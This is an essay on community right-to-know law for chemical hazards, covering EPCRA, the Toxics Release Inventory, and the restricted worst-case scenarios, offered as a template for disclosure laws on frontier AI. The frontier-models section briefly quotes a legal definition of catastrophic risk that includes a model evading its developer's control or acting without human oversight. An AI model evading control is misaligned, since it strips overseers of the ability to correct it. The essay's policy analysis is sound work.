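# Community right-to-know as a template for public disclosure of AI hazards

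## What community right-to-know requires, and what it would mean for AI

Community right-to-know is the principle that people may learn what hazardous substances companies hold and release near them. Congress wrote it into US law in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA). Under the act, thousands of industrial plants report which dangerous chemicals they keep on site and how much they release to local planners, fire departments, state governments and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Anyone may read most of these reports. Advanced AI raises a similar problem because a few companies build systems that could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and those companies know far more about the danger than outsiders do. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to disclose some of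 what they know.

According to EPA's *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years*, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed 3,800 people and injured tens of thousands in December 1984, and a leak from the company's plant at Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred residents to the hospital the following August. Congress passed EPCRA to help American communities prepare for such accidents and find out which chemicals might cause one.

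### The four duties

Emergency planning under the act is local. Each governor appoints a state emergency response commission, which appoints a committee for every planning district. There are more than 3,000 districts nationwide. *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know* (2017), the text in the United States Code, requires each committee to include elected officials, police, firefighters, health workers, journalists, community groups and plant owners. A plant that holds an "extremely hazardous substance" above the threshold weight that EPA sets for it must notify the commission and the committee, name a coordinator, and give the committee whatever information it needs. The committee then writes an emergency plan that covers the routes trucks use to carry the chemicals, nearby hospitals, ways to determine whom a release would reach, and evacuation. The committee reviews the plan every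 year and sends a copy to the state commission, and anyone can read it.

When more than a set quantity of a listed substance escapes, the plant must immediately notify the state commission and the local committee's emergency coordinator in every area the release is likely to affect. It can do this by telephone, radio or in person. The notice must name the chemical, estimate the amount released, and give the time and duration, the known health risks, and precautions such as evacuation. The plant must then send a written follow-up as soon as practicable, which the public may read. Plants need not report a release that exposes only people on the site. Since 2018, according to EPA's *What is EPCRA?*, Congress has also required state commissions to tell the state's drinking water agency about releases, so that water systems downstream hear of them promptly.

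A plant reports its stored chemicals to the local committee, the state commission and the local fire department. It files a safety data sheet for each hazardous chemical, or a list of those chemicals, and every March it files an inventory form for the previous year. The basic form, called Tier I, gives ranges of quantities for whole categories of hazard. The Tier II form lists each chemical separately, including how and where in the plant it is stored. Anyone may ask in writing for a plant's Tier II information, and the commission or committee must answer within 45 days. If it lacks the information, it must get it from the plant for any chemical that the plant stored in amounts above 10,000 pounds. For smaller amounts, the person asking must explain why they need the information, and the officials may decline. A plant can have a chemical's exact location withheld from the public, but not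 from the fire department, which may inspect the site.

The annual release reports feed the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a national database that EPA must make available to anyone by computer. In the original design, a manufacturing plant with at least ten full-time employees reports each listed toxic chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. The plant files one form per chemical with EPA and the state by July 1. Each form, signed by a senior manager, shows how much of the chemical entered air, water and land. The numbers are often estimates, because Congress let plants use data they already had and required no new measurement. Any person may petition EPA to add a chemical to the list or remove one, and EPA has 180 days to start a rulemaking or publish its reasons for refusing.

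EPA's *Community Right-to-Know* describes a resident visiting the committee or commission during working hours to see plans and inventories, after a yearly notice in the local newspaper. The release data were much more convenient to get because they were available remotely from the start.

Companies can withhold only the specific identity of a chemical as a trade secret. They must still name its general class, submit the withheld name to EPA, and show, among other things, that disclosure would probably do them substantial competitive harm and that rivals could not easily discover the identity by reverse engineering. Anyone may petition EPA to overturn a trade secret claim, and a company that makes a frivolous claim faces a $25,000 penalty. Companies cannot withhold the identity from notices of accidental releases. A doctor or nurse treating an exposed patient in an emergency can obtain the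 name at once and sign a confidentiality agreement later. The law thus gives different people different amounts of detail about the same chemical, an arrangement known as tiered disclosure.

### Suing over a missing report

Congress let citizens as well as EPA enforce the law. Any person may sue a plant that fails to submit a written follow-up notice, a safety data sheet or list, a basic inventory form or a toxic release form. EPA's *Chapter 10. EPCRA Section 326* (2022) also lists citizen suits against EPA itself, state governors, and state and tribal commissions, for instance for failing to give the public a way to obtain the information. A court can order the plant to file and impose a civil penalty, which the statute caps at $25,000 per violation for inventory and release forms, with each day counting as a new violation. The court can also make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees.

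Citizens can sue a plant over missing paperwork, but not over the release itself or a failure to give immediate notice by telephone. In EPA's example in *Civil action attorney and court fees, awarding of fines*, a waste treatment plant releases chlorine, gives no initial notice and refuses to write the follow-up; the citizen's case rests on the missing follow-up. The person suing must give 60 days' warning, and cannot proceed if EPA is already pursuing the violation diligently. In 1995 a federal appeals court narrowed the right further. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *Atlantic States Legal Found. v. United Musical Instruments, U.S.A., Inc* (1995), citizens cannot sue over a late release report if the company files it before the suit begins. Because of the warning period, a plant that has missed its deadline has two months to file and escape the suit.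 That may satisfy a citizen who only wants to see the data, but it does little to deter late filing.

AI law has so far differed, at least in Illinois. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new act there, and private parties have no right to sue under it, according to the law firm Clark Hill.

### How disclosure is supposed to reduce harm

Some of the information disclosed under EPCRA is directly useful to the people who read it. A fire crew that knows what a warehouse contains can choose how to approach it, even if the owner changes nothing. The annual release form helps less directly, because a neighbor who reads it has no control over the emissions.

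Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call this route the "action cycle". A government requires an organization to disclose new information, users take it in and weigh it, they act differently, and the discloser notices that change, weighs it and responds. With toxic releases, an environmental group might rank local factories by their emissions, residents might complain or a newspaper might report the ranking, and a manager worried about the company's reputation might cut the emissions. The cycle works only if every step happens. The paper also distinguishes policies that have effects from policies that are effective, meaning that they achieve their purpose. A nutrition label meant to reduce heart disease and other illness has an effect but isn't effective if it leads shoppers to switch to cookies with fewer calories but more saturated fat. Weil, Fung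 and colleagues (2006) published the analysis in a peer-reviewed journal, in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*.

On their account, the cycle works when the information becomes part of decisions people already make. For that, it has to be useful to them, easy to understand, and available at the right time and place. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades met all these conditions. The county made restaurants post an A, B or C in the window, customers moved toward the better grades, kitchens became cleaner, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. Attempts to disclose medical errors in hospitals went badly by comparison. Telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome took investigation and expert judgment, patients had little choice of hospital, and often few people were present to notice an error. AI incidents look more like the hospital case, because it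 can be hard to establish whether a model misbehaved or merely malfunctioned, and the developer may be the only witness.

The cycle can also start before any data is published. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first release data reached the public, because managers anticipated the reaction. Users may therefore not have to act if disclosers believe that they will, but somebody has to be in a position to make that belief credible.

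The same research group also described the limits of disclosure. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen US and international policies and judged such policies frequently ineffective or counterproductive, with information that was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, said governments should look for another tool when no agreed measure exists, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. They suggested a ban where people's varied responses to disclosure would leave the public exposed to an unacceptable hazard, and gave mercury in food as the example. They also gave intermediaries a large part in the cycle, since a group that translates technical data for residents may make it usable, or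 may have its own agenda.

Weil and colleagues distinguish this "targeted transparency", which aims to change what companies do, from broader right-to-know policies such as the Freedom of Information Act, which opened government files to the public. EPCRA fits both categories. Giving people access to the release form is enough to satisfy a right to know what a nearby plant emits, but justifying the form as a way to reduce pollution requires evidence that pollution fell. Both reasons can support disclosure of AI hazards, but the second depends on a working action cycle. Fung and colleagues based their model of that cycle on cases such as food labels, school report cards and factory emissions, so applying it to AI is an inference.

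### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The state laws apply to frontier models, which are very large general-purpose AI systems. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adopts the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois does too. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. All three states reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

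A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to mass harm. In its findings, the California legislature mentions AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Each large developer defines its own thresholds for when a capability could pose a catastrophic risk; the legislature did not list dangerous capabilities the way EPA lists toxic chemicals.

They did define catastrophic risk, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things. It may give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do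 something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The state definition covers only sudden disasters like the one at Bhopal. EPCRA covers those too, but its release reports also cover slow harm. EPA may list a chemical because long exposure to it causes cancer or birth defects, even without a single identifiable incident. The state definition excludes harm that AI does gradually to many people, however large the total.

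The thresholds for coverage also differ. EPCRA covers plants based on how much hazardous material they handle, while the AI laws cover developers based on how much computation they use, which is at best a rough proxy for what the finished model can do. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem when they found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. They told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

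### Four questions for each case

Any disclosure scheme has to choose a unit of reporting. Under EPCRA, the unit is a plant with an address and, in the release reports, one chemical at one plant in one year, so a reader can compare two plants, or the same plant in two years. An AI scheme could report by model, developer, data center or incident, and the choice would affect what readers can compare.

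Chemical plants mostly report weights in common units such as pounds, though a pound of benzene and a pound of chlorine are not equally dangerous. Nobody has an equivalent unit for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and the lack of an agreed measure is one of the conditions under which Weil and colleagues advise against relying on disclosure.

Under EPCRA, who can read a disclosure depends on the document and sometimes on the specific line. The fire department can see a tank's location, which may be withheld from the public, and a treating physician can learn the name of a chemical that is kept from competitors. Companies can likewise be required to enter their AI models or incidents in an official register that is not public.

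People who read a disclosure may have no useful way to act on it. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous substances in workplaces had little impact, partly because workers had few options about where to work and little power to change conditions. Residents near a chemical plant have somewhat more options. They can prepare to evacuate, press the owner, sue for a missing form or petition EPA about the list of covered chemicals, and some of them can move. Most people who read that an AI model has a dangerous capability can take no comparable step, so more of the response falls to governments, other companies and researchers.

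## The Toxics Release Inventory: what publishing each plant's releases achieved

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known test of whether disclosure alone can reduce a hazard. It requires plants to report their releases but not to reduce them. Reported releases have fallen by more than half since the late 1980s, but researchers disagree about how much of that fall publication caused. If it caused very little, a similar scheme for AI would be much less useful than the inventory's reputation suggests.

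### One plant and one chemical

The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a watchdog group, used EPA's databases to identify a plant in Port Neches, Texas, as the country's largest source of ethylene oxide in the air. Companies use this gas to sterilize medical equipment and make other chemicals. Indorama Ventures runs the plant, which, according to EPA's *Site Specific Information for Ethylene Oxide (EtO)*, formerly belonged to Huntsman.

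Each year the plant fills in Form R for this one chemical. EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026) divides the form into two parts. The first gives the site's name, location, parent company and public contact. In the second, the plant reports the largest amount of the chemical it had on site during the year and the amounts it released into the air, water and land. It lists "fugitive" air emissions, which leak from equipment such as valves and pumps, separately from "stack" emissions, which leave through a chimney or vent. It also reports waste sent elsewhere, treatment and recycling. The plant also reports how its output compared with the year before, which helps readers tell whether releases fell because the process became cleaner or because the plant produced less. EPA expects each form to take 22 to 36 hours.

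The law accepts estimates, so the plant can estimate its releases by mass balance, subtracting the ethylene oxide that left in products and waste from the amount it started with. It can also multiply its number of valves by a published average leak rate, called an emission factor, or use another engineering calculation. A code on the form shows which method the plant used and whether it monitored continuously or only occasionally, according to Sphera's *Determination Methods*, a help page for reporting software.

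EPA first publishes the year's data as plants submitted them, without analyzing trends, and adds corrections later. The full process is slow. EPA published its analysis of the 2022 releases in March 2024, using data it had made public the previous October (EPA 2024). A leak in January 2022 therefore took about 21 months to appear in that dataset.

In the public database, all this work appears as a short row of numbers. RecallCheck's *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC Port Neches Facility*, an undated copy of one entry under the former owner's name, shows 8,895 pounds of fugitive emissions and 11,285 pounds from stacks, for a total of 20,180 pounds. It shows zero for water and for every kind of land disposal. More recently, according to the Environmental Integrity Project, Indorama reported 8.1 tons (about 16,200 pounds) for 2023 and 6.9 tons (about 13,800 pounds) for 2024. The 2023 figure comes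 from separate federal and Texas air inventories, so it may not match the TRI exactly.

### Five features that made the data usable

Companies reported pollution to the government before 1986, but nobody could add the reports together. Water permits measured oxygen demand and air permits measured the combined weight of many organic compounds, so neither showed how much of any one chemical a factory released. This account comes from a source quoted in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a *California Law Review* article that is otherwise very critical of the inventory. Each figure on the inventory's Form R covers one listed substance at a named site in a calendar year, in a common unit, and anyone can download the results.

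Because the inventory names each site, a resident can look up the plant across the road, and a journalist can add up the releases from all the plants that belong to one parent company. Plants report releases of chemicals on a set list, which began with 320 and nearly doubled in 1994, according to *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know* (Wolf, 1996). By 2022 the list had 827 chemicals, though plants reported only 522 of them, according to E&E News' *EPA touts 21% drop in toxics emissions since 2013*. EPA's *2024 TRI Preliminary Dataset* warns that other plants nearby may be releasing toxic chemicals without having to report them.

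Plants report in pounds, except for dioxins, which they report in grams. For most chemicals, a plant that sends less than 1,000 pounds a year to a public sewage works may report a range instead of an exact figure, according to J. J. Keller's *Toxic chemical release reporting form and instructions*. But the unit and the yearly deadline stay the same, which keeps the figures comparable.

Open access mattered because EPA did little to explain the data. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* quotes the agency's position that it was "not in the retail information business". The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, built a website called Scorecard that showed where releases occurred and how they compared in severity, and another project listed the hundred largest emitters. The Environmental Defense Fund and most of the other groups have since stopped this work. Copies of the data also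 vary in quality. One, RecallCheck, marks ethylene oxide as not a carcinogen, although EPA has classed it as a known human carcinogen since 2016.

Release figures in pounds also don't reflect changes in what scientists know about a chemical's danger. In 2016, EPA concluded that ethylene oxide was 30 times more toxic to adults than it had thought, and 60 times more toxic to children, but a plant releasing the same amount still reported the same number of pounds. To estimate the danger to people in Port Neches and neighboring Groves, the Environmental Integrity Project and two research teams sampled the air in August 2026. Five-day averages at three residential sites were 172, 75 and 50 parts per trillion. Breathing 11 parts per trillion for a lifetime carries a cancer risk of one in 10,000, the highest that EPA considers acceptable. Five summer days of sampling cannot establish a lifetime's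 exposure, but EPA estimated in 2024 that the plant added a cancer risk of one in 500.

*The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported that the agency omitted cancer risk estimates from its latest national air pollution data, after publishing them for more than two decades, but still released the raw pollution figures. In 2023, Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists had used the estimates to map 23 sterilization plants that contributed to elevated cancer risk, and campaigners used the map to press for tighter limits. Anyone repeating the work with new data would have to model the risk from the raw figures.

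### How far releases fell, and why

Reported releases fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 2005, according to EPA figures in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*. EPA later announced a 54 percent fall from 1998 to 2023, while the US economy grew by 74 percent. EPA's summary of the 2023 data reports a 21 percent fall over the latest ten-year period, with 21,669 plants reporting 3.3 billion pounds of releases in 2023. These percentages cannot be combined into a single trend because the chemical list grew and EPA added mines and power stations, which the original law did not cover.

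Much of the recent decline has no obvious connection with anyone reading the data. Metal mines contributed most to the ten-year fall up to 2022, according to EPA (2024). Land disposal, largely by those mines, makes up about two thirds of all reported releases, so the national total depends heavily on one industry. Releases to air fell by 245 million pounds between 2014 and 2023, and power stations accounted for 138 million of that. Only power stations that burn coal or oil have to report, so one that closes or switches to natural gas drops out of the inventory. Federal limits on acid gases from coal plants also took effect during the decade. Manufacturers, the first industry the law covered, reduced their releases by 15 percent over the same period.

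The number of reporting plants fell by only 2 percent in the ten years to 2022, so closures could not explain a 21 percent fall in releases unless the plants that left were unusually large. Closures may still matter within individual industries.

A plant can also report lower releases without polluting less. It can switch to an unlisted chemical that may be no safer. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* describes other "paper changes", in which a company redefines a process so that it no longer counts, changes its method of estimation, or shifts the release to another firm.

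The early figures are a poor baseline. According to Wolf, EPA believed that nearly 30,000 companies had to report for 1987, and about 10,000 of them did not. The share that failed to report stayed near 30 percent for years. Congress's auditors concluded in 1990 that most of these companies were small or medium-sized and did not know about the requirement. Among plants that did report, early checks found that true amounts could be as much as 2.5 times the reported ones. The missing reports may have made the decline look smaller than it was, because any companies that learned of the requirement and began to file would have added to the later totals.

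### Did publication cause any of it?

Nobody had comparable data from before the first reports, and the requirement took effect nationwide at once. Researchers therefore had no earlier trend to extend and no unaffected group of similar plants to use as a control. Instead, they looked for companies or states where disclosure might have had a stronger effect.

James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies that had reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day EPA published the first data in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries. This is the most direct evidence that investors' reactions led to cuts, but a company whose figures shocked investors may have had an unusually bad year, or unusually cheap cuts available,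 and its emissions might have fallen anyway.

A year later, Madhu Khanna, Wilma Quimio and Dora Bojilova studied chemical companies over several rounds of disclosure, from 1990 to 1994. The companies that lost market value later released less at their own sites, but they sent more waste elsewhere. The total amount of toxic waste they generated hardly changed.

Comparisons between states gave conflicting results. Don Grant and Andrew Jones (2004) used plant-level data and concluded that right-to-know programs had probably never had a net effect on manufacturers' environmental performance. Hyunhoe Bae, Peter Wilcoxen and David Popp (2010) found that health risks fell most in states that analyzed the data and publicized the results. If they are right, explaining the release figures to the public may matter more than publishing the raw numbers.

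### The revisionist case and the best reply to it

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* concludes from this literature that the inventory neither made companies pollute less nor usefully informed the public. It attributes the inventory's reputation to two early stock-market studies and EPA's own totals, and says legal scholars overlooked the later, less favorable research because most of it appeared outside law journals.

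The article says disclosure can change behavior through persuasion, market pressure or legal pressure, but finds that only legal pressure works reliably. Customers rarely act on environmental information. Share prices recover quickly, while equipment to cut emissions is expensive. California's Proposition 65 did better because it requires companies to warn consumers about listed chemicals in their products, and some companies removed the chemicals to avoid the warning. Filing Form R was not enough of a burden to have the same effect, since EPA estimated in 2002 that each form cost a company about $1,100.

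It also argues that weak disclosure laws can do harm. Politicians and the public may believe they have dealt with a problem and lose interest in stricter rules. Companies with skilled analysts may benefit more from the published data than the communities it was meant for.

Some of the studies the article cites support a less sweeping conclusion. Khanna and colleagues found that on-site releases fell and off-site transfers rose, so companies physically changed where their waste went. The article cites their study for its claim that companies which appeared to cut emissions were largely manipulating the reporting requirements. If a treatment works destroyed the waste, the factory's neighbors were better off and nobody else was worse off, but if another site released it, the harm moved there. Either way, the companies had responded to disclosure, even though they did not generate less waste.

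Covered plants in every state were already reporting to the federal inventory, so comparing states can show whether a state's own efforts added anything, but not what would have happened without the federal inventory.

As Fung and colleagues reported, manufacturers promised large cuts nearly a year before the first data came out, so a study that starts with the first published figures will miss any reductions companies made in anticipation. The inventory has also had some of the legal force that the article recommends. Wolf reports that EPA used it as one of its main tools for finding companies that broke hazardous waste law, and planned to use it to choose sites for inspection.

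There is fairly good evidence that disclosure changed what some companies did with their waste in the first few years, but poor evidence that it caused most of the 58 percent fall. None of these studies separates the effect of publication from the other causes well enough to estimate its share.

### Why companies responded

Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, warned that nobody could assume one disclosure program's success would carry over to another unless they knew how the first had worked. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* quotes the warning approvingly, and it also applies to AI.

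The inventory worked partly by showing managers their own company's total pollution, which did not require the public to read anything. Companies had previously recorded their pollution permit by permit, and managers had never seen it added up. The usual example is the chemical company Monsanto, which promised dramatic cuts soon after Congress passed the law. A total can surprise a manager only once, which may be why the success stories *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* found all date from the inventory's early years.

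Embarrassment is harder to measure, and the article finds little data to support an effect on reputation. But Cohen noted that reported releases fell further in states where more people belonged to environmental organizations. Organized pressure may explain this, or those states may simply have had stricter regulators.

The published figures also let a company compare itself with its rivals. A manager who sees a competitor making the same product with half the releases learns that a cut is possible and can no longer claim otherwise. Companies also dislike being near the top of a public list, even when their releases are legal, and they can get off it by cutting faster than the others.

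Investors reacted too, but *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reports that the effect on share prices was brief. They may have reacted for financial reasons rather than out of disapproval, since a large release can be a sign of future lawsuits, cleanup costs or a badly run plant.

The public figures made it easy to identify the Port Neches plant as the country's largest emitter of ethylene oxide, but they could not replace a rule limiting emissions. EPA held an online meeting in 2021 to answer residents' questions about the gas. In 2024 it adopted a rule requiring chemical plants to monitor ethylene oxide at their boundaries and control it more tightly. In 2025 President Trump exempted 52 plants from the rule for two years, including Port Neches, according to the Environmental Integrity Project.

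### What an AI measure could copy

A named source is the easiest of the five features to copy. An AI report can name the developer and the model, but it would also have to specify the version, because developers update their models and other people modify them. Open access is also technically simple, but a detailed account of a dangerous capability may help an attacker, while the number of pounds of a chemical that leaked from a plant's valves usually does not.

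A government could also draw up a list of dangerous capabilities, which California has not done, and let people petition to extend it. The list would have to change faster than EPA's does. According to Water Online's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency On PFAS Pollution* (2026), EPA added one more PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in February 2026. The first reports on it are due in July 2027. A developer could release a model and replace it in that time, so a report with each new model would be more useful than a yearly one.

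The main obstacle to doing the same for AI is the lack of a common unit. The fugitive and stack emissions at Port Neches can be added into a meaningful total, but a model's scores of 60 percent on a virology test and 40 percent on a set of hacking exercises cannot. Even on one test, a rise from 40 to 60 percent may add much more or much less danger than a rise from 60 to 80. The score also depends on which tools the tester lets the model use and how long the tester lets it work.

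AI disclosure may not need a unit that can be added up across hazards, as pounds can be across chemicals. A total that combines mining waste with ethylene oxide is a poor measure of danger. The useful comparisons are between years for the same chemical at the same plant, or between plants that make the same product, and these require only a consistent measure. A regulator could come close to having one by running the same test under the same conditions on every covered model and reporting each capability separately.

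The measure would soon have to change. As models improve, they answer nearly every question correctly, and the test can no longer distinguish between them or show whether the danger is still growing. The regulator would have to introduce harder tests and run the old and new ones on the same models for a while so that their results could be compared. EPA has a milder version of this problem whenever it adds an industry. It left natural gas processing plants out of its ten-year chart because they did not have to report before 2022.

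Training compute, which the state laws already use to decide which models they cover, is the closest AI equivalent to the pounds reported in the Toxics Release Inventory. It can be added up and compared across developers and years. But nobody can convert computing operations into risk the way EPA converted ethylene oxide emissions into a chance of cancer.

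## Worst-case chemical accident scenarios: published, then restricted

The Toxics Release Inventory counts chemicals that have already escaped. Another law, the Clean Air Act, requires thousands of plants to prepare worst-case scenarios, which estimate how far a plant's largest possible release would spread and how many people live within that distance. Congress ordered the scenarios in 1990 and intended the public to have them. In August 1999, less than two months after the first ones were due, Congress restricted access to them because the FBI and other agencies feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets.

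### What a plant has to work out

EPCRA had no provisions for preventing accidents. According to EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000), Congress added a prevention program to the Clean Air Act because major releases kept happening. A plant must join the program if it holds more than a threshold amount of any of 140 substances. The National Safety Council's *Evaluating Chemical Hazards in the Community* (1999) counts 77 acutely toxic substances and 63 flammable ones.

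Each plant sends EPA a risk management plan. It contains a five-year accident history, a description of how the plant prevents accidents and would respond to one, and the worst-case scenario. Most plants add an "alternative" scenario, a smaller but more likely accident.

EPA imposed few specific safety measures, relying partly on neighbors and local officials to read the published plans and press for such measures. Many plants already followed other safety rules, so the scenario and the public plan may have been the only significant new requirements for them.

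Suppose a wastewater treatment plant stores chlorine for disinfection in two one-ton cylinders. EPA's *Supplemental Risk Management Program Guidance for Wastewater Treatment Plants* sets the threshold for chlorine at 2,500 pounds, so two cylinders bring the plant into the program, though one would not. The worst-case scenario counts only the largest single vessel. The plant must therefore assume that 2,000 pounds escape in ten minutes, or 200 pounds a minute.

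The plant must also assume weather that barely disperses the gas, with a wind of only 1.5 meters per second (3.4 miles per hour) and very stable air. In EPA's tables, the cloud then travels 3.0 miles across open country, or 1.3 miles through a town, before its concentration falls to three parts per million. Most people could breathe that concentration for an hour without irreversible harm or symptoms that would stop them from escaping, according to the National Safety Council, but people closer to the plant would breathe higher concentrations.

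The plant draws a circle with that radius and estimates how many people live inside it. A 1.3-mile circle covers about 5.3 square miles, so in a town with 3,000 residents per square mile it would contain about 16,000 people. The plant also reports whether the circle includes schools, hospitals, prisons or parks. It uses a full circle because nobody can know the wind direction in advance, though a real cloud would drift one way and reach only some of these people.

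Larger vessels produce much larger circles. For a 90-ton rail car of chlorine, the worst-case distance in a town is 14 miles, and the circle covers more than 100 times the area of the circle for a one-ton cylinder. A plant that replaced its rail car with one-ton cylinders would greatly shrink its worst-case circle. But it might have more small leaks, which the worst-case figure would not include, because workers would connect and disconnect cylinders more often.

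The worst-case scenario describes a hazard but not its probability, so a carefully run plant and a careless one with identical chlorine cylinders can report the same distance. Plants may count passive protections such as dikes and walls if these would survive the accident, but must assume that anything needing power or an operator fails. The models are also rough. The National Safety Council warned that distances beyond six miles are particularly uncertain, although plants must report distances of up to 25 miles.

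### The plan to put the scenarios online

EPA designed an electronic form to collect all the plans in one database, and many members of its advisory committee wanted the whole database on the internet. The FBI and intelligence officials objected. They worried that anyone in the world could search for an American plant to attack and leave no record of the search, according to EPA and the Department of Justice's proposed rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000). EPA agreed to leave the scenarios off its website.

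But under recent amendments to the Freedom of Information Act, EPA might still have had to give the same database to anyone who asked for it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked the disclosure requirement in *The Clean Air Act's Federal Terrorist Assistance Program* (May 1999). MapCruzin, a right-to-know website, blamed an industry campaign against disclosure and argued that terrorism was a pretext. EPA still intended to post each plant's name, address and chemicals, along with the software that plants used to calculate their scenarios, and MapCruzin argued that a terrorist would need nothing more.

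Congress responded by passing the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act (1999). It exempted the scenarios from the Freedom of Information Act for a year and told the president to use that time to assess how much posting them online would increase the risk of terrorism and how far public disclosure would encourage plants to prevent accidents. If the president issued a rule on access within the year, the exemption would become permanent. The Justice Department and EPA, acting for the president, issued the rule on August 4, 2000, one day before the deadline.

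The "fuels regulatory relief" in the title was a separate concession by Congress, which exempted flammable fuels that a plant burns itself or a retailer holds for sale. According to the National Safety Council, propane distributors and users made up 44 percent of the 66,000 plants the program was originally expected to cover. About 15,000 plants had filed plans by 2000.

The act also required most plants to hold a public meeting within 180 days, summarize their scenarios there, and certify to the FBI director that they had done so. Small businesses could post a notice instead. Early reports suggested that very few people came, even when invited individually. EPA found that companies did better when they took the information to places such as shopping malls.

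### Who may see what

The rule is an elaborate example of tiered disclosure. The table follows the text of *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) as it stood in August 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Reader | Access | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local officials, including firefighters and emergency planners | Full scenarios, normally as electronic files | Only for preventing, planning for or responding to accidents |
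| Qualified researchers, including those from industry and public interest groups | Full scenarios with the plants named | No publication |
| Visitors to federal reading rooms | Paper copies for ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus all plants that could affect the planning district where they live or work | Photo identification for the ten, proof of home or workplace for the local plants, and a signature for both |
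| Visitors to local agencies that choose to offer access | Paper copies for plants that could affect the district | No identification required |
| Anyone online | Technical assumptions such as wind speed, terrain and safety equipment, and whether a given address might fall inside any plant's circle | None |

The public database therefore leaves out the distance and the number of people, the two results a resident would most want. Someone who enters a home address can learn that it may be inside a danger zone, but not which plant is responsible. The system refers them to agencies that can help identify the plant.

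Visitors to a reading room may take handwritten notes but may not photocopy a plan or take it away. Some rooms require an appointment at least three days ahead, according to EPA and the Department of Justice's fact sheet *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000). The monthly limit was meant to stop anyone from quickly assembling a national database. The agencies set it at ten plants because 82 percent of the counties with any covered plants had no more than ten. They added unlimited access to plans for local plants after commenters pointed out that people in the most industrial areas, who had the most reason to look, would reach the limit.

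The act restricts documents more tightly than the facts in them. A fire chief may tell a public meeting that a chlorine release could travel 1.3 miles and reach 16,000 people, but may not hand out the page of the plan with those figures. Officials and researchers also may not publish a statewide or national ranking of named plants based on the scenarios. Such rankings were one of the main ways the Toxics Release Inventory embarrassed companies, so the ban removes much of the pressure that publication was supposed to create.

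An official or researcher who willfully breaks the rules faces a fine for each disclosure, with each plant counting as a separate offense, up to $1 million in a calendar year. Congress ruled out prison. A plant can publish its own scenario, after which officials may share it too. By August 2000, about 1,000 plants had told EPA that they had published theirs.

The ban does not apply to ordinary visitors, so a determined group could copy plans by hand and post its notes. The Justice Department accepted that risk because it expected that copying would take a long time and that readers would trust the notes less than an official document.

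EPA found in 2000 that many local officials would not obtain or discuss the scenarios for fear of being penalized for an accidental disclosure, although the act punishes only willful ones.

### The case for secrecy

The Department of Justice made the security case in its *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000), which the two agencies summarized in the proposed rule. The department argued that terrorists increasingly wanted to cause mass casualties but found chemical weapons hard to make or obtain. Blowing open a tank at an industrial plant might look like an easier way to cause them, especially since many plants were near large populations.

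It then ranked the contents of the scenarios by how much they would help an attacker. The distance, the population and the map were the most dangerous, because they would let someone compare 15,000 plants and pick the one where a release would do the most damage. The chemical, its quantity and how it would escape came next, since they gave a rough idea of how to cause a release. Safety equipment came last, partly because other sections of the plans already described it.

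The department gave great weight to how people would get the information. A person who has to visit an office, show a driver's license and sign a sheet leaves a trace, which criminals generally avoid doing. An online database would give an anonymous reader abroad the same facts, already sorted and searchable.

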